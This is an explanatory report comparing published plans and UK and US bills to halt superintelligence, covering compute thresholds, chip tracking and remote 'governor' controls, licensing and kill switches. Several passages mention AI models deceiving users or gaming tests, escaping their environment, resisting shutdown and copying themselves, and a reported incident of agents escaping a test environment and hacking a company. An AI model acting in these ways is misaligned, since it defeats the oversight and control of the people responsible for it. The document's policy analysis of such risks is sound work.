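# National laws as the first step towards halting superintelligence

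## What a halt on superintelligence means and why plans begin with national law

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that would far exceed humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it, though several leading AI companies say they intend to. A halt on superintelligence is a set of legal limits meant to stop anyone from building it, either permanently or until developers can show that they can do so safely. Since 2024, campaigners, researchers and a few legislators have published plans for such a halt. Most of these plans treat an international treaty as eventually necessary, but several call for countries to pass their own laws first. In September 2026, legislators in the United Kingdom and the United States put forward bills to ban superintelligence.

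### What counts as superintelligence

Definitions of superintelligence are broadly similar, but their wording varies, which matters once a definition is written into criminal law. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defines it as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, a petition with more than 71,000 signatures, uses nearly the same test. *The Direct Institutional Plan*, from the campaign group ControlAI, sets a higher bar by describing systems more intelligent than all of humanity combined. A machine could outperform the best chemist at chemistry and the best lawyer at law without matching eight billion people working together.

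The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which ControlAI drafted for the UK, doesn't measure intelligence but counts an AI system as superintelligent if it could seriously damage national security because it can defeat or get around the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Sanders and Casar's US bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers any system that is either capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, or able to match human performance across a broad range of tasks, including after easy modification.

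That last test is the loosest. An AI could meet it by matching humans on a broad range of tasks, without far surpassing them or covering nearly all tasks. This is close to what researchers usually call artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at human level across all cognitive domains. Scher and colleagues expect AGI to arrive before superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) goes further and argues that AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The sponsors' summary allows that reading.

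In September 2026 President Donald Trump told the United Nations that the US government would start calling artificial intelligence "super intelligence" in its official communications, according to RTL Today's *'Globalist scheme': Trump renames AI "super intelligence," rejects international oversight* (2026). This is a separate source of confusion, because the term would then cover an ordinary customer-service chatbot.

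### How developers train and run frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so this year's frontier models will soon lose that status. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, such as summarising a contract, writing software or producing a picture.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, describes how developers make these models. A model is a neural network, a web of simple calculating units joined by connections whose strengths are called weights. Training begins with pre-training, in which a developer feeds the network huge amounts of text, images or sound, and an automated procedure adjusts the weights each time the model makes a mistake. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model,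 for instance by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Running a finished model is called inference. When someone asks a chatbot to plan a holiday, the model uses what it learned in training to compute an answer. Training is the main source of new abilities and takes place in a small number of expensive facilities, whereas inference runs all day for around a billion people. A law can therefore limit the training of new models and leave existing ones running.

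Bengio and colleagues found that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from giving models more computing time when they are used, so they can work through a problem in steps before answering. A law that covered only pre-training would therefore miss part of what makes a model more capable.

### Counting FLOP and counting chips

Plans for a halt measure computing power, or "compute", in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers. Total FLOP gives the size of a training run, and FLOP per second gives the speed of the hardware.

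Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If all eight billion people on Earth each did one sum per second without resting, they would need about two billion years to do that many.

A compute threshold is an amount of FLOP, or of FLOP per second, above which a rule applies. Proposals differ on where to set it. Scher and colleagues would forbid new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, about one five-hundredth of the Grok 4 figure, so companies could not repeat runs they have already done. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, in the *How to not build AGI* chapter of Keep the Future Human, proposes an initial cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, twice the Grok 4 figure, which would have allowed every training run known so far. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about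 fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, even a limit set at ten times the largest run would start to restrict new runs in about a year and a half.

Aguirre concedes that compute, measured in FLOP, is only a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. Developers also keep finding better methods, so a model trained next year will probably be more capable than one trained with the same amount of compute today. The advantage of FLOP is that an inspector can check it.

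National laws can target the chips that frontier models need. Software costs almost nothing to copy and crosses borders in seconds, but these chips are scarce, expensive and very hard to manufacture. Aguirre compares large amounts of compute to enriched uranium. The supply chain for advanced chips is narrow, and ownership of compute is concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held around 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The largest data centre it knows of, built for Anthropic and Amazon at New Carlisle, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips (a standard yardstick), a power capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts and a price of $35 billion. Epoch AI, a nonprofit with no legal powers, tracks such sites using satellite images and building permits. A government with the power to demand records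 should be able to track them much better.

The location of AI chips does not show who is using them or for what. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) points out that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. A compute registry, an official record of who holds or uses large amounts of AI computing power, would therefore need to list renters as well as owners. In 2025 OpenAI split its compute about evenly between serving users and research and development, so a count of its chips would not show how much training it was doing. Aguirre thinks the chips themselves could help, since manufacturers could make them confirm their location or stop after a licensed amount of work.

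Aguirre also expects this to get harder. As hardware improves, the same computing power fits into smaller clusters, and better algorithms may reduce the compute that a dangerous system needs. Advocates of a halt treat this as a reason to hurry.

### Why some people want a halt

The main argument for a halt is that developers may not be able to control a superintelligence. Engineers train a model instead of writing its behaviour line by line, and nobody can read the resulting weights well enough to explain why the model made a particular choice or predict how it would act in a new situation. Scher and colleagues argue that developers who cannot reliably stop today's models from deceiving users or gaming their tests are not on course to control something far more capable, and that humanity might not recover from the first failure. They worry especially about automated AI research. If each system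 helps to build a better successor, a process called recursive self-improvement, AI might go from human level to superintelligence in months or a few years.

Others reject the premise that superintelligence is dangerous. In his speech to the United Nations, Trump likened warnings about it to predictions of climate catastrophe and dismissed both. The computer scientist Yann LeCun argues that superintelligent machines would have no built-in desire to preserve themselves and so no reason to resist human control. People who accept either view have little reason to want any kind of halt, so the debate over national law is mostly among people who take the danger seriously.

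### Bans, pauses and rules on use

Newspapers and politicians often confuse three different measures. A ban on developing superintelligence forbids building one kind of system. A pause on frontier development stops work on any model beyond the current level, whether or not anyone thinks it would be superintelligent. Rules on use let companies build what they like but govern what happens afterwards, as traffic and product-safety laws do for self-driving cars.

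A narrow ban on superintelligence would probably still allow a company to train a somewhat better coding assistant. A pause would stop the project. Rules on use would let the company train and sell the assistant, perhaps with conditions on where customers could run it.

The US bill combines the first two. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that it would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI. According to the sponsors' summary, the pause would last until a new federal regulator had its rules and review process in place. The Future of Life Institute's petition asks for a ban that would end once there was broad scientific agreement on safety and strong public support. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 rather than ban it or stop work completely, according to Axios' *First look* (2026),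 because it thinks people can slow the technology but cannot prevent it.

The word "halt" is ambiguous. MIRI's *Summary* of its governance research uses it for a moratorium on all frontier AI development, which is a long pause in the sense above. It distinguishes this from an "off switch", the ability to monitor and restrict AI later. A government could build an off switch without ever using it.

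Bans also tend to become more like pauses once someone drafts them in detail. A law that forbids only the finished superintelligence would apply too late, so drafters also cover precursors, such as resources, capabilities or research aims that bring superintelligence closer. The UK bill, for example, treats work designed to make an AI system materially better at hacking as facilitating superintelligence, so it might well cover work on a coding assistant.

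### Three phases, starting at home

A phased plan to halt superintelligence starts with national measures, moves to an international agreement, and then allows AI that its institutions judge safe. The clearest example is *A Narrow Path*, which ControlAI published in October 2024. It numbers its phases from zero.

Phase 0, "Safety", consists of laws and institutions that countries should create immediately to prevent the development of AI that people cannot control. These first-phase measures include a training licence, which a developer must obtain before training a model above a compute threshold. Phase 1, "Stability", adds international institutions so that rivalry between states or a secret project does not undo the national rules. Phase 2, "Flourishing", focuses on the science of measuring intelligence and of building powerful AI that stays under human control.

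*A Narrow Path* claims that the measures in its first phase, if correctly carried out, would keep anyone from developing superintelligence for 20 years. That can only be true if every country able to build it adopts and enforces the measures. The UK bill aims only to prevent development within the United Kingdom and to secure progress towards an international agreement.

Plans begin with national law, even though it cannot achieve a halt on its own, partly because only states can make criminal law. A treaty binds governments, but sending a company director to prison for building a forbidden machine requires a domestic statute. The UK bill provides for sentences of up to life and the US bill for up to 20 years, while a company's voluntary promise carries no such penalty.

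National laws can also come sooner, because a parliament can legislate without a rival power's consent, while a treaty that includes the leading AI countries needs theirs. In September 2026 the leaders of more than 20 countries, most of them European, called for binding safety measures on advanced AI, but RTL Today noted that neither China nor the United States endorsed the idea. ControlAI wants individual countries to legislate anyway and use their example to build the agreement and pressure that a treaty would need.

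A treaty would also depend on national law. The draft by Scher and colleagues is international from the outset, but it relies on domestic police and intelligence agencies to find the chips and on legal prohibitions to stop dangerous research. A country that already has a compute registry and a licensing office would have much of that enforcement system running before it signed a treaty.

However, Keep the Future Human lists the prohibition of superintelligence among the problems that need international rules, because a company can usually get around a local ban by moving. A national ban also doesn't cover the work that foreign companies do in their own countries.

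So the practical question for any government is what its country gains and loses by acting first. One answer is that a country should ban superintelligence now, because its law would restrain the developers within its reach and help bring about a treaty. A second is that a country's restraint should depend on what others do. In Keep the Future Human's *Example implementation of a gate closure*, for instance, the United States asks companies to pause and warns other governments that it may lift the pause if they do not take similar steps. A third is that no country should halt alone, because less cautious developers elsewhere would carry on. Scher and colleagues stress this danger even though they want a halt.

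## What the published plans ask countries to do first

Four published plans are detailed enough to compare provision by provision. ControlAI wants every country to prohibit dangerous kinds of AI and license large training runs now. Anthony Aguirre wants the United States to pause only the largest runs and register smaller ones. Scher and colleagues, who drafted MIRI's treaty, propose the strictest limits but don't ask any country to adopt them alone. The AI Futures Project's main plan also starts with an agreement between the United States and China, though the group has since suggested how the US government could slow American companies first.

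To compare the plans, suppose a company wants to train a model using 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is about a tenth of the estimate for Grok 4 and ten times the figure for gpt-oss-120B, which OpenAI released in 2025 for anyone to download. If an H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, as Scher and colleagues assume, the run would take 10,000 of these chips about two months.

### Licences and prohibitions in every country

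ControlAI's plan is meant for any country, including those without a frontier AI company. Under Phase 0 of *A Narrow Path*, each country would set up a regulator independent of politicians. The regulator could stop a training run, take away a developer's licence, prosecute offenders and, in extreme cases, dissolve a company and auction its assets.

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief on national legislation, proposes three licences. A developer would need a training licence for any run above 10²⁵ FLOP, and to get one it would have to submit a plan for managing the risks, including how it would shut down a system that proved too dangerous. A cloud company or data centre would need a compute licence if it operated above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, and would then have to track its hardware and check who its customers are. Anyone who built an application on a licensed model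 would need an application licence. The regulator would grant this automatically unless the application made the model significantly more capable, so a travel agency could add a chatbot to its website with little difficulty.

The compute licence covers even small operators. Its limit of 10¹⁷ FLOP per second is the capacity of about 100 H100 chips, worth roughly $3 million at 2025 prices. A university might own a cluster of that size, which would need more than three years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. But the low limit would give the regulator something close to a full compute registry and make it harder for a company to spread a large run across many small sites.

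The brief also prohibits four kinds of AI, whatever the size of the training run:

- superintelligent AI, meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks
- "unbounded" AI, for which the developer has no safety case (a robust argument that the system won't use specified dangerous capabilities)
- AI that can escape its designated environment, or that reaches outside systems to a degree the regulator considers unsafe, even with permission
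- AI that improves or develops other AI

The rule on unbounded AI may be the strictest of these. ControlAI wants companies to show, before they run a model, that it will not use forbidden capabilities. The brief leaves the regulator to decide how much proof is enough. Because models are so hard to predict, a demanding regulator might find that no frontier model passes, while a lenient one might accept good test results.

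The rule on AI that improves AI is also broad. It applies particularly to systems "not directly written by humans", meaning those produced by training, which *A Narrow Path* calls "found systems". That exempts most ordinary software, but not chatbots. Read literally, the rule would stop engineers from asking a chatbot to fix the code that trains the next model, as they now routinely do.

The general version of ControlAI's brief *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* would let the regulator withdraw licences, delete AI systems and pursue developers under criminal law if they break the prohibitions. The UK edition has the same thresholds and names the AI Security Institute, a government research body, as the regulator. It leaves out the sentence on deletion and criminal charges, although a board could still order a shutdown.

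The company in the example would need a training licence because its run is five times the threshold. Its data centre would need a compute licence. The regulator could still refuse the project if the finished model was likely to fall into one of the four prohibited groups.

ControlAI sets no formal condition for moving from national law to a treaty, beyond enough consensus and pressure to negotiate one.

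### A high ceiling and chips that need permission

In Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, Aguirre describes how the United States could begin without waiting for Congress. Citing national security, the executive branch would ask companies to stop any new training run that might exceed 10²⁷ FLOP. The request would cover every company based in the US and every foreign company that does business there or uses chips made there.

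Within about a year, the government would require developers to register all runs above 10²⁵ FLOP in a federal database. Chipmakers would have to add controls to their products. Any high-speed cluster capable of 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, or about 1,000 H100s, would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing. Hardware holders would report how much computation their hardware had done.

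Keep the Future Human's *Chapter 8* explains how this permission would work. Each chip signs messages with a secret cryptographic key stored inside it. The governor, normally the company that sold the chip, licenses a fixed amount of computation. Once the chip has used this up, it stops until a new signed permission arrives. The governor can also check where a chip is by timing its replies. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres. A list stored in the hardware could also limit which other chips each chip connects to, so that nobody could secretly join thousands into a larger cluster.

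Aguirre says today's chips already have the hardware for a first version, though a robust system would need changes to later generations. Scher and colleagues are less confident. They point out that owners could decline to install the update, and that inspectors must locate a chip before they can check it. A government that wanted to enforce a pause soon would probably have to rely mostly on company records and inspections.

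Aguirre's Keep the Future Human proposes a second limit, of 10²⁰ FLOP per second, on the computing speed used to run an AI. That is about the speed of 100,000 H100s. The proposal is unusual because most limits in these plans apply only to training.

Below the two ceilings, Keep the Future Human relies on liability and licensing. Developers of a system that is highly autonomous, general and capable would be liable for any harm it caused, whether or not they were at fault. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. Aguirre wants legislators to clarify liability early because full regulation is slow. The EU's AI Act took about three and a half years from proposal to coming into force. Licensing would follow, with stricter conditions for more capable systems.

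The company in the example would have to register its training run but could go ahead, since 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP is one-twentieth of the ceiling. Once licensing was in place, the requirements would depend on the model. Keep the Future Human requires only registration before training if a model is strong in two of autonomy, generality and intelligence, but if it is strong in all three, the government must first approve a safety and security plan. An AI agent that could finish long programming jobs by itself would plausibly be strong in all three.

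Keep the Future Human also counts data preparation, fine-tuning and the training of any larger model that supplied training material towards the total. If the company trained its new model on answers from a model the size of Grok 4, it would have to report 5.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is still under the ceiling, but above the 10²⁶ FLOP limit for Aguirre's exemption from strict liability.

Aguirre also thinks it would be wise to forbid AI that can improve itself autonomously, but he sets no limit on how much AI a company's own researchers may use. His next phase would start almost immediately, because the US would open talks with other governments when it announced its conditional pause. The US, China and other countries that make advanced chips would then negotiate a treaty and set up an agency like the one that inspects nuclear facilities.

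### A strict treaty with modest preparation at home

The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside a monitored facility. These are treaty terms rather than proposed national laws, so they would bind a country only after it joined.

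The same is true of their limits on research. Member states would ban some work on better AI algorithms and more efficient AI chips and monitor the rest, but allow research on narrow uses such as medical diagnosis. Each state would need a domestic agency to keep in touch with researchers and impose penalties. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers in total, which is a manageable number.

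Scher and colleagues ask governments to take much milder steps today. Under their domestic proposals, aimed mainly at the US, AI companies would share information about important advances with officials. A government team would assess new models, and a White House-led body would coordinate strategy. Another agency would study the national security effects of advanced AI, including automated AI research, and officials would rehearse their response to an emergency. Governments would also recruit specialists, pay for research on chip controls and avoid building secret data centres. The proposals include no ban or training licence. The closest they come to a new restriction is a call to regulate how AI agents interact as those abilities appear.

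Scher and colleagues also sketch a route to the treaty, which they present as one possibility, not a recommendation. The US and China would start with a joint declaration on responsible AI and begin tracking chips and research. They would then exchange confidential information each year and warn each other of major training runs. They would negotiate a training ban only at the third stage, and it would take effect at the fourth. Scher and colleagues see little point in a country halting alone, because they estimate that a US pause would gain only around six months.

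Of the domestic measures the plans propose, tracking chips would do the most to make a ban enforceable. Authorities should be monitoring clusters of more than 1,000 H100s before the treaty begins. They could use sales records to find out who had bought chips, and inspect buildings that used an unusual amount of electricity. On the treaty's first day, they would secure clusters of more than 10,000 chips. They would have until day 10 to secure those above 1,000, until day 100 for those above 100, and until the second year for the smallest clusters the treaty covers.

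The limit of 16 chips follows from the training ban. Sixteen H100s running continuously would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, giving inspectors a fair chance of noticing. But they could reach 10²² FLOP in about a week, so small unapproved runs would be much harder to catch.

Under the treaty, the company in the example could not train its model, because the run is 50 times the limit. Before the treaty, it could train the model without a licence, though it might have to tell US officials about any important advance, and the US might later notify China of the run.

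### Limits on how AI companies use their computers

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a detailed scenario of what its authors think should happen. In it, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. International coordination comes before serious domestic regulation, so the plan requires little of the United States alone.

In August the AI Futures Project suggested that the opposite order might be better in practice. It had spent most of a week on the question after more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to control the pace of automated AI development. The group's *How to pace the US frontier* offers four options for domestic rules, which it describes as tentative and none of which has a FLOP threshold.

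The simplest option is a temporary pause on making frontier models more capable, including those companies keep for internal use. The government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve outside customers. AI Futures Project thinks this would need almost no preparation. But companies could use the pause to collect data for their next model, and their engineers would keep finding cheaper ways to run existing ones.

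A less drastic option would make companies use at least 70% of their computing power for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for developing better models. But safety research and capabilities research overlap, and companies have an incentive to label their work "safety". AI Futures Project would address this by making companies publish the results and nearly all the code. A company that used the safety share to improve its models would then pay the full cost while its competitors got the benefit. The group would start with a safety share of about 5% and raise it if the system worked. It would also stop companies from training on customers' data or buying AI-generated data, since either would let them disguise development as customer service.

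Alternatively, the government could limit the AI that companies use in their own research, for example to models that finished training at least nine months earlier. This is the most precise rule on automated AI research in any of the four plans. The faster AI improves, the further a nine-month-old model falls behind a new one, so the rule would have little effect while progress is slow and a large effect if AI has started to improve itself quickly. Auditors would have to decide which uses counted as AI research, and AI Futures Project thinks they could learn to do this.

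In the long term, AI Futures Project would prefer a direct limit on risk. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate how likely each company was to cause an existential catastrophe, and the government might require that figure to stay below 1% a month. Three companies at that limit would together pose a risk of about 40% over a year and a half. The group admits that such a risk is enormous by the standards of aviation, but gives an example in which development at full speed carries a 75% risk. However, the estimates would rely on judgement, and the group warns that companies would lobby the assessors and that a hostile government could use the system to punish a company it disliked.

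AI Futures Project would generally introduce the options in this order, choosing either the split of computing power or the age limit. It is confident that strict limits make sense once AI can fully automate software engineering. In August, its members' median forecasts for that milestone fell between 2027 and 2030. Its members disagree about whether to impose strict limits sooner, but all want the government to test moderate ones now. The group would move to international limits whenever that became feasible, preferably early.

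A pause would stop the example company's run, while the split might only delay it. A company with the whole New Carlisle data centre, which has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, could in theory finish the run in under a day. With 5% of the site, it would need two and a half weeks. The age limit would allow the run but bar the researchers from using the latest models to prepare it. Under the risk limit, whether the run could go ahead would depend on the assessors' estimate.

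### Why the limits differ a thousandfold

Aguirre would ban training above 10²⁷ FLOP, while Scher and colleagues would ban it above 10²⁴. ControlAI would require developers to have a licence starting at 10²⁵, so its threshold is not directly comparable with the two bans.

*Taking control* (2023), an earlier proposal for an AI moratorium, had a "danger threshold", above which a regulator would supervise development, and a higher "moratorium threshold", above which the law would forbid it. Aguirre's plan and the MIRI plan by Scher and colleagues also have two thresholds, and in each the ban starts at 100 times the lower one. Both of MIRI's thresholds are a thousandth of Aguirre's.

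Ordinary AI regulation uses similar computing thresholds to trigger lighter duties. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists 10²⁵ FLOP in the EU's AI Act and 10²⁶ in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since withdrawn. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), 10²⁶ has become a standard trigger for extra scrutiny, and governments are meant to raise it over time so that it affects only a few frontier systems. Under the halt plans, by contrast, the limits may have to fall as developers learn to do more with less computing power.

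The gap between the two bans is mainly due to their different targets. Aguirre's ceiling is meant to stop a runaway to superintelligence. Keep the Future Human concedes that a limit on computing power is unlikely to prevent dangerous AGI unless the limit is quite low, and relies on liability and licensing to address AGI. Aguirre chose 10²⁷ because no model that existed when he wrote exceeded it, and says a different number might prove better.

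Scher and colleagues want to stop earlier, before anyone builds an AGI that can automate AI research. Nobody knows how much training that would take, so they would rather set the limit too low than too high. It would be illegal to train even DeepSeek-R1 again, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

They also cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁷ FLOP today would need 10²⁴ in a little over six years.

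However, a lower ceiling is harder to enforce. A cluster of 1,000 H100s can reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days but would need more than 30 years to reach 10²⁷. A government could police Aguirre's ceiling by concentrating on the largest data centres, which are hard to hide, but it would also have to find much smaller clusters, at home and abroad, to police MIRI's. A country acting alone could therefore enforce Aguirre's ceiling more easily, but would benefit less, since no known training run has reached that level.

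### The four plans side by side

| | ControlAI | Keep the Future Human | Scher and colleagues | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who starts** | Any country | United States | United States and China together | United States |
| **Prohibitions** | Superintelligent AI, unbounded AI, AI that can escape, AI that improves AI | Training above 10²⁷ FLOP; running AI above 10²⁰ FLOP per second | Before the treaty: none. Under it: training above 10²⁴ FLOP and some research | Pause option: any improvement to frontier models |
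| **Other thresholds** | 10²⁵ FLOP for a training licence; 10¹⁷ FLOP per second for a compute licence | 10²⁵ FLOP for registration; 10¹⁸ FLOP per second for remote permission | Before the treaty: tracking from 1,000 H100s. Under it: approval from 10²² FLOP, monitoring above 16 H100s | No FLOP threshold; 70% of compute for customers and 25% for published safety research |
| **Compute registry** | Hardware tracking and customer checks by licence holders | Federal database of training runs; usage reports from hardware holders | Government chip tracking before the treaty; compulsory declarations under it | None; auditors inside companies |
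| **Licensing** | Training, compute and application licences | Tiers based on autonomy, generality and intelligence | Before the treaty: none. Under it: approval for medium-sized runs | None; a limit on assessed risk as the last option |
| **Automated AI research** | Ban on AI that improves or develops AI | Ban on AI that improves itself autonomously | Before the treaty: government study. Under it: ban on research towards superintelligence | One option: only models at least nine months old |
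| **Trigger for the next phase** | Enough consensus and pressure for a treaty | Talks from the start of the pause | Success of US–China transparency measures | An international agreement becomes feasible |
| **A run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP** | Needs a licence | Needs registration, and possibly approval | Legal before the treaty, illegal under it | Illegal during a pause; otherwise depends on the option |

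## The case for a national ban before any treaty

Of the four plans, only ControlAI's would have every country restrict AI now, whatever other countries do. Several politicians have taken up the same position. In the UK, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September 2026, and Des Browne, a former defence secretary, has called for a UK ban. In the US, Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and unveiled it on 23 September. All four politicians also want a treaty, but they don't think their countries should wait for one.

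### A danger to the country that builds it

Supporters of a national ban argue that superintelligence would threaten whichever country built it. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, Sobel told the House of Commons that superintelligence would be a "rogue power stationed inside our data centres", able to seize critical infrastructure and run influence operations. Sobel, Sanders and Casar all cite a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked another company.

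Browne worked on nuclear disarmament for much of his career. In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a guest commentary for a defence think tank, he argues that even a nuclear weapon is only an instrument. It can't improve itself, copy itself or resist being switched off, whereas a superintelligence could do all three. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, some of the scientists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that this was extremely unlikely and went ahead. Browne says the scientists who now warn about AI can't offer such reassurance, because they see no technical way to control a system more intelligent than people.

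Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti (2026), replies in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that no country has an interest in anyone, including itself, building such a system. If he is right, countries have no reason to race, and a country that gave up superintelligence first would lose nothing worth having.

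That conclusion depends on superintelligence being uncontrollable. If a developer found a reliable way to control it, a country that had held back could lose a great deal. Miotti answers that one developer's solution wouldn't stop a less careful company or country from building superintelligence without it. This is a good reason for governments to regulate everyone, but a weaker one for the careful country to stop. The argument for a national ban is also weaker for AI just short of superintelligence, which could be very profitable and which both bills restrict.

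A British ban could not stop a Californian company from losing control of a system in Texas, and Browne accepts that the UK can't solve the problem alone. The case for a national ban is stronger in the United States, because American companies own most of the world's AI computing power.

### Why company promises are not enough

Sanders and Casar direct much of their argument at AI companies, and Casar complains that cutting-edge AI is less regulated than the average food truck. Their announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, quotes past promises by three companies. In 2023 Anthropic said it would pause scaling its models, delay releasing them, or both if the technology outpaced its safeguards. In 2025 Meta and OpenAI said they would stop development if their systems became too dangerous to operate safely.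 The sponsors want to turn these promises into law.

They also overstate their case by saying that none of the companies has taken meaningful steps to keep its word. Miotti notes that in April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release because it could carry out cyberattacks, and delaying a release was one of the steps Anthropic had promised. But this was Anthropic's own decision, and a competitor with a similar model could have decided differently.

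Some critics, including people in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory national pause without an international agreement. Casar told reporters that no other industry makes voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk, according to Roll Call. This is an argument against relying on voluntary promises, but it doesn't address the objection of critics who would accept a compulsory pause if China had one too.

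Some of the companies' staff support the US bill. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) quotes a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. The engineer thinks the most likely outcome of the current path is an existential catastrophe.

### Why law should come before diplomacy

Browne, like ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*, proposes that Britain first prohibit superintelligence at home and then build a coalition of states to prohibit it everywhere.

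The argument for passing a national ban before any treaty is that a government can't credibly ask others to forbid what it permits. Suppose a British minister urged China to close a superintelligence project while a laboratory in London was working on one. Chinese officials would have good reason to suspect that Britain just wanted to get ahead. If the laboratory's directors already faced prison under British law for such work, the request would at least be consistent with Britain's own rules.

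Miotti cites nuclear weapons as evidence that such diplomacy can work. People doubted that countries could agree to limit the spread of these weapons, yet nobody has used one in war since 1945. This is some evidence that rivals can cooperate on a dangerous technology. It doesn't show that one of them should give it up first, because the nuclear powers kept their own weapons while asking other countries to go without.

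Supporters also worry about time. Like Aguirre, Miotti expects better algorithms and hardware to make monitoring harder, and perhaps impossible within a few years. For now, advanced AI depends on a few companies. Nvidia in the United States designs most of the best chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced ones, and ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print them. Countries in an agreement could use export controls and sanctions against anyone outside it who tried to build superintelligence. Britain has none of these companies, so it would have to rely mostly on persuasion.

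National governments can act quickly when they want to. After Anthropic released Fable 5, a scaled-back version of Mythos, the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic had to disable them. Miotti thinks such measures fall far short of what is needed, but the episode shows that one government can take a frontier model out of use without a treaty.

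In PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, Sobel accepts that his bill may not produce an international agreement by itself, but says it would force the government to face the threat. He and Browne think Britain is well placed to lead, since it hosted the first global AI safety summit in 2023 and set up the first government institute to test AI models. It will also chair the G20 in 2027. Browne points out that the institute, now called the AI Security Institute, only does research and voluntary testing of companies' models.

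Sobel had earlier proposed a "kill switch" amendment to a cybersecurity bill. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* explains that the measure would let a minister order British data centres to shut down in an AI emergency. Sobel still supports the idea, but he expects a superintelligence to resist shutdown and copy itself. He also wants a ban on building superintelligence because a kill switch might come too late.

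### What the UK bill would forbid

ControlAI wrote the UK bill with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, and its full draft dates from May 2026. Pinsent Masons quotes the definition of superintelligence from the version Sobel introduced, and it is almost identical to the draft's. That version also has the draft's main elements, including controls on precursors, new criminal offences and a duty to seek a treaty, though finer details may have changed.

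Sobel introduced the bill as an individual MP rather than on behalf of the government, and such private member's bills rarely become law. Figueiredo (2026) reported the same day, in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, that the government would not support the bill but was exploring narrower measures on national security.

ControlAI's draft defines superintelligence by the power to defeat state authorities, but much of the draft deals with three kinds of precursor.

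Precursor resources are measurable inputs that developers need to build superintelligence. The Home Secretary would have to list computing power as one and could add others. The draft sets no FLOP threshold, but it counts only hardware designed mainly to speed up AI work, so an ordinary office computer would not qualify.

Precursor skills are abilities that suggest an AI system is getting close to superintelligence. The Home Secretary would have to list four:

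- breaking into computer systems
- manipulating people into seriously harmful actions
- acquiring enough money to pay for infrastructure, staff or other resources
- developing dangerous technology, such as biological weapons or armed robots

An AI system counts as having one of these skills only if it can use the skill without meaningful human direction. A model that could choose a bank and break into its systems by itself would meet this condition, but one that helps a security engineer test a bank's defences while the engineer directs each step would not.

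Precursor accelerants are research goals that would make superintelligence much more likely or feasible. The Home Secretary would have to list automated AI research as one, defined as the goal of having AI systems do a substantial part of AI development with little human direction. This covers choosing what to investigate, designing and training models, creating training data and designing AI chips. The definition excludes work where a person specifies or approves the aims and methods before each important stage. An engineer could still ask a chatbot to fix training code if they approved the plan first. ControlAI's brief on a new regulator would forbid that if read literally.

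The draft would make it a crime to intentionally or recklessly develop superintelligence or help bring it about. Helping would include automated AI research and work designed to improve a precursor skill. Developers couldn't defend themselves by saying they meant to do good, followed a voluntary safety code or were researching something else.

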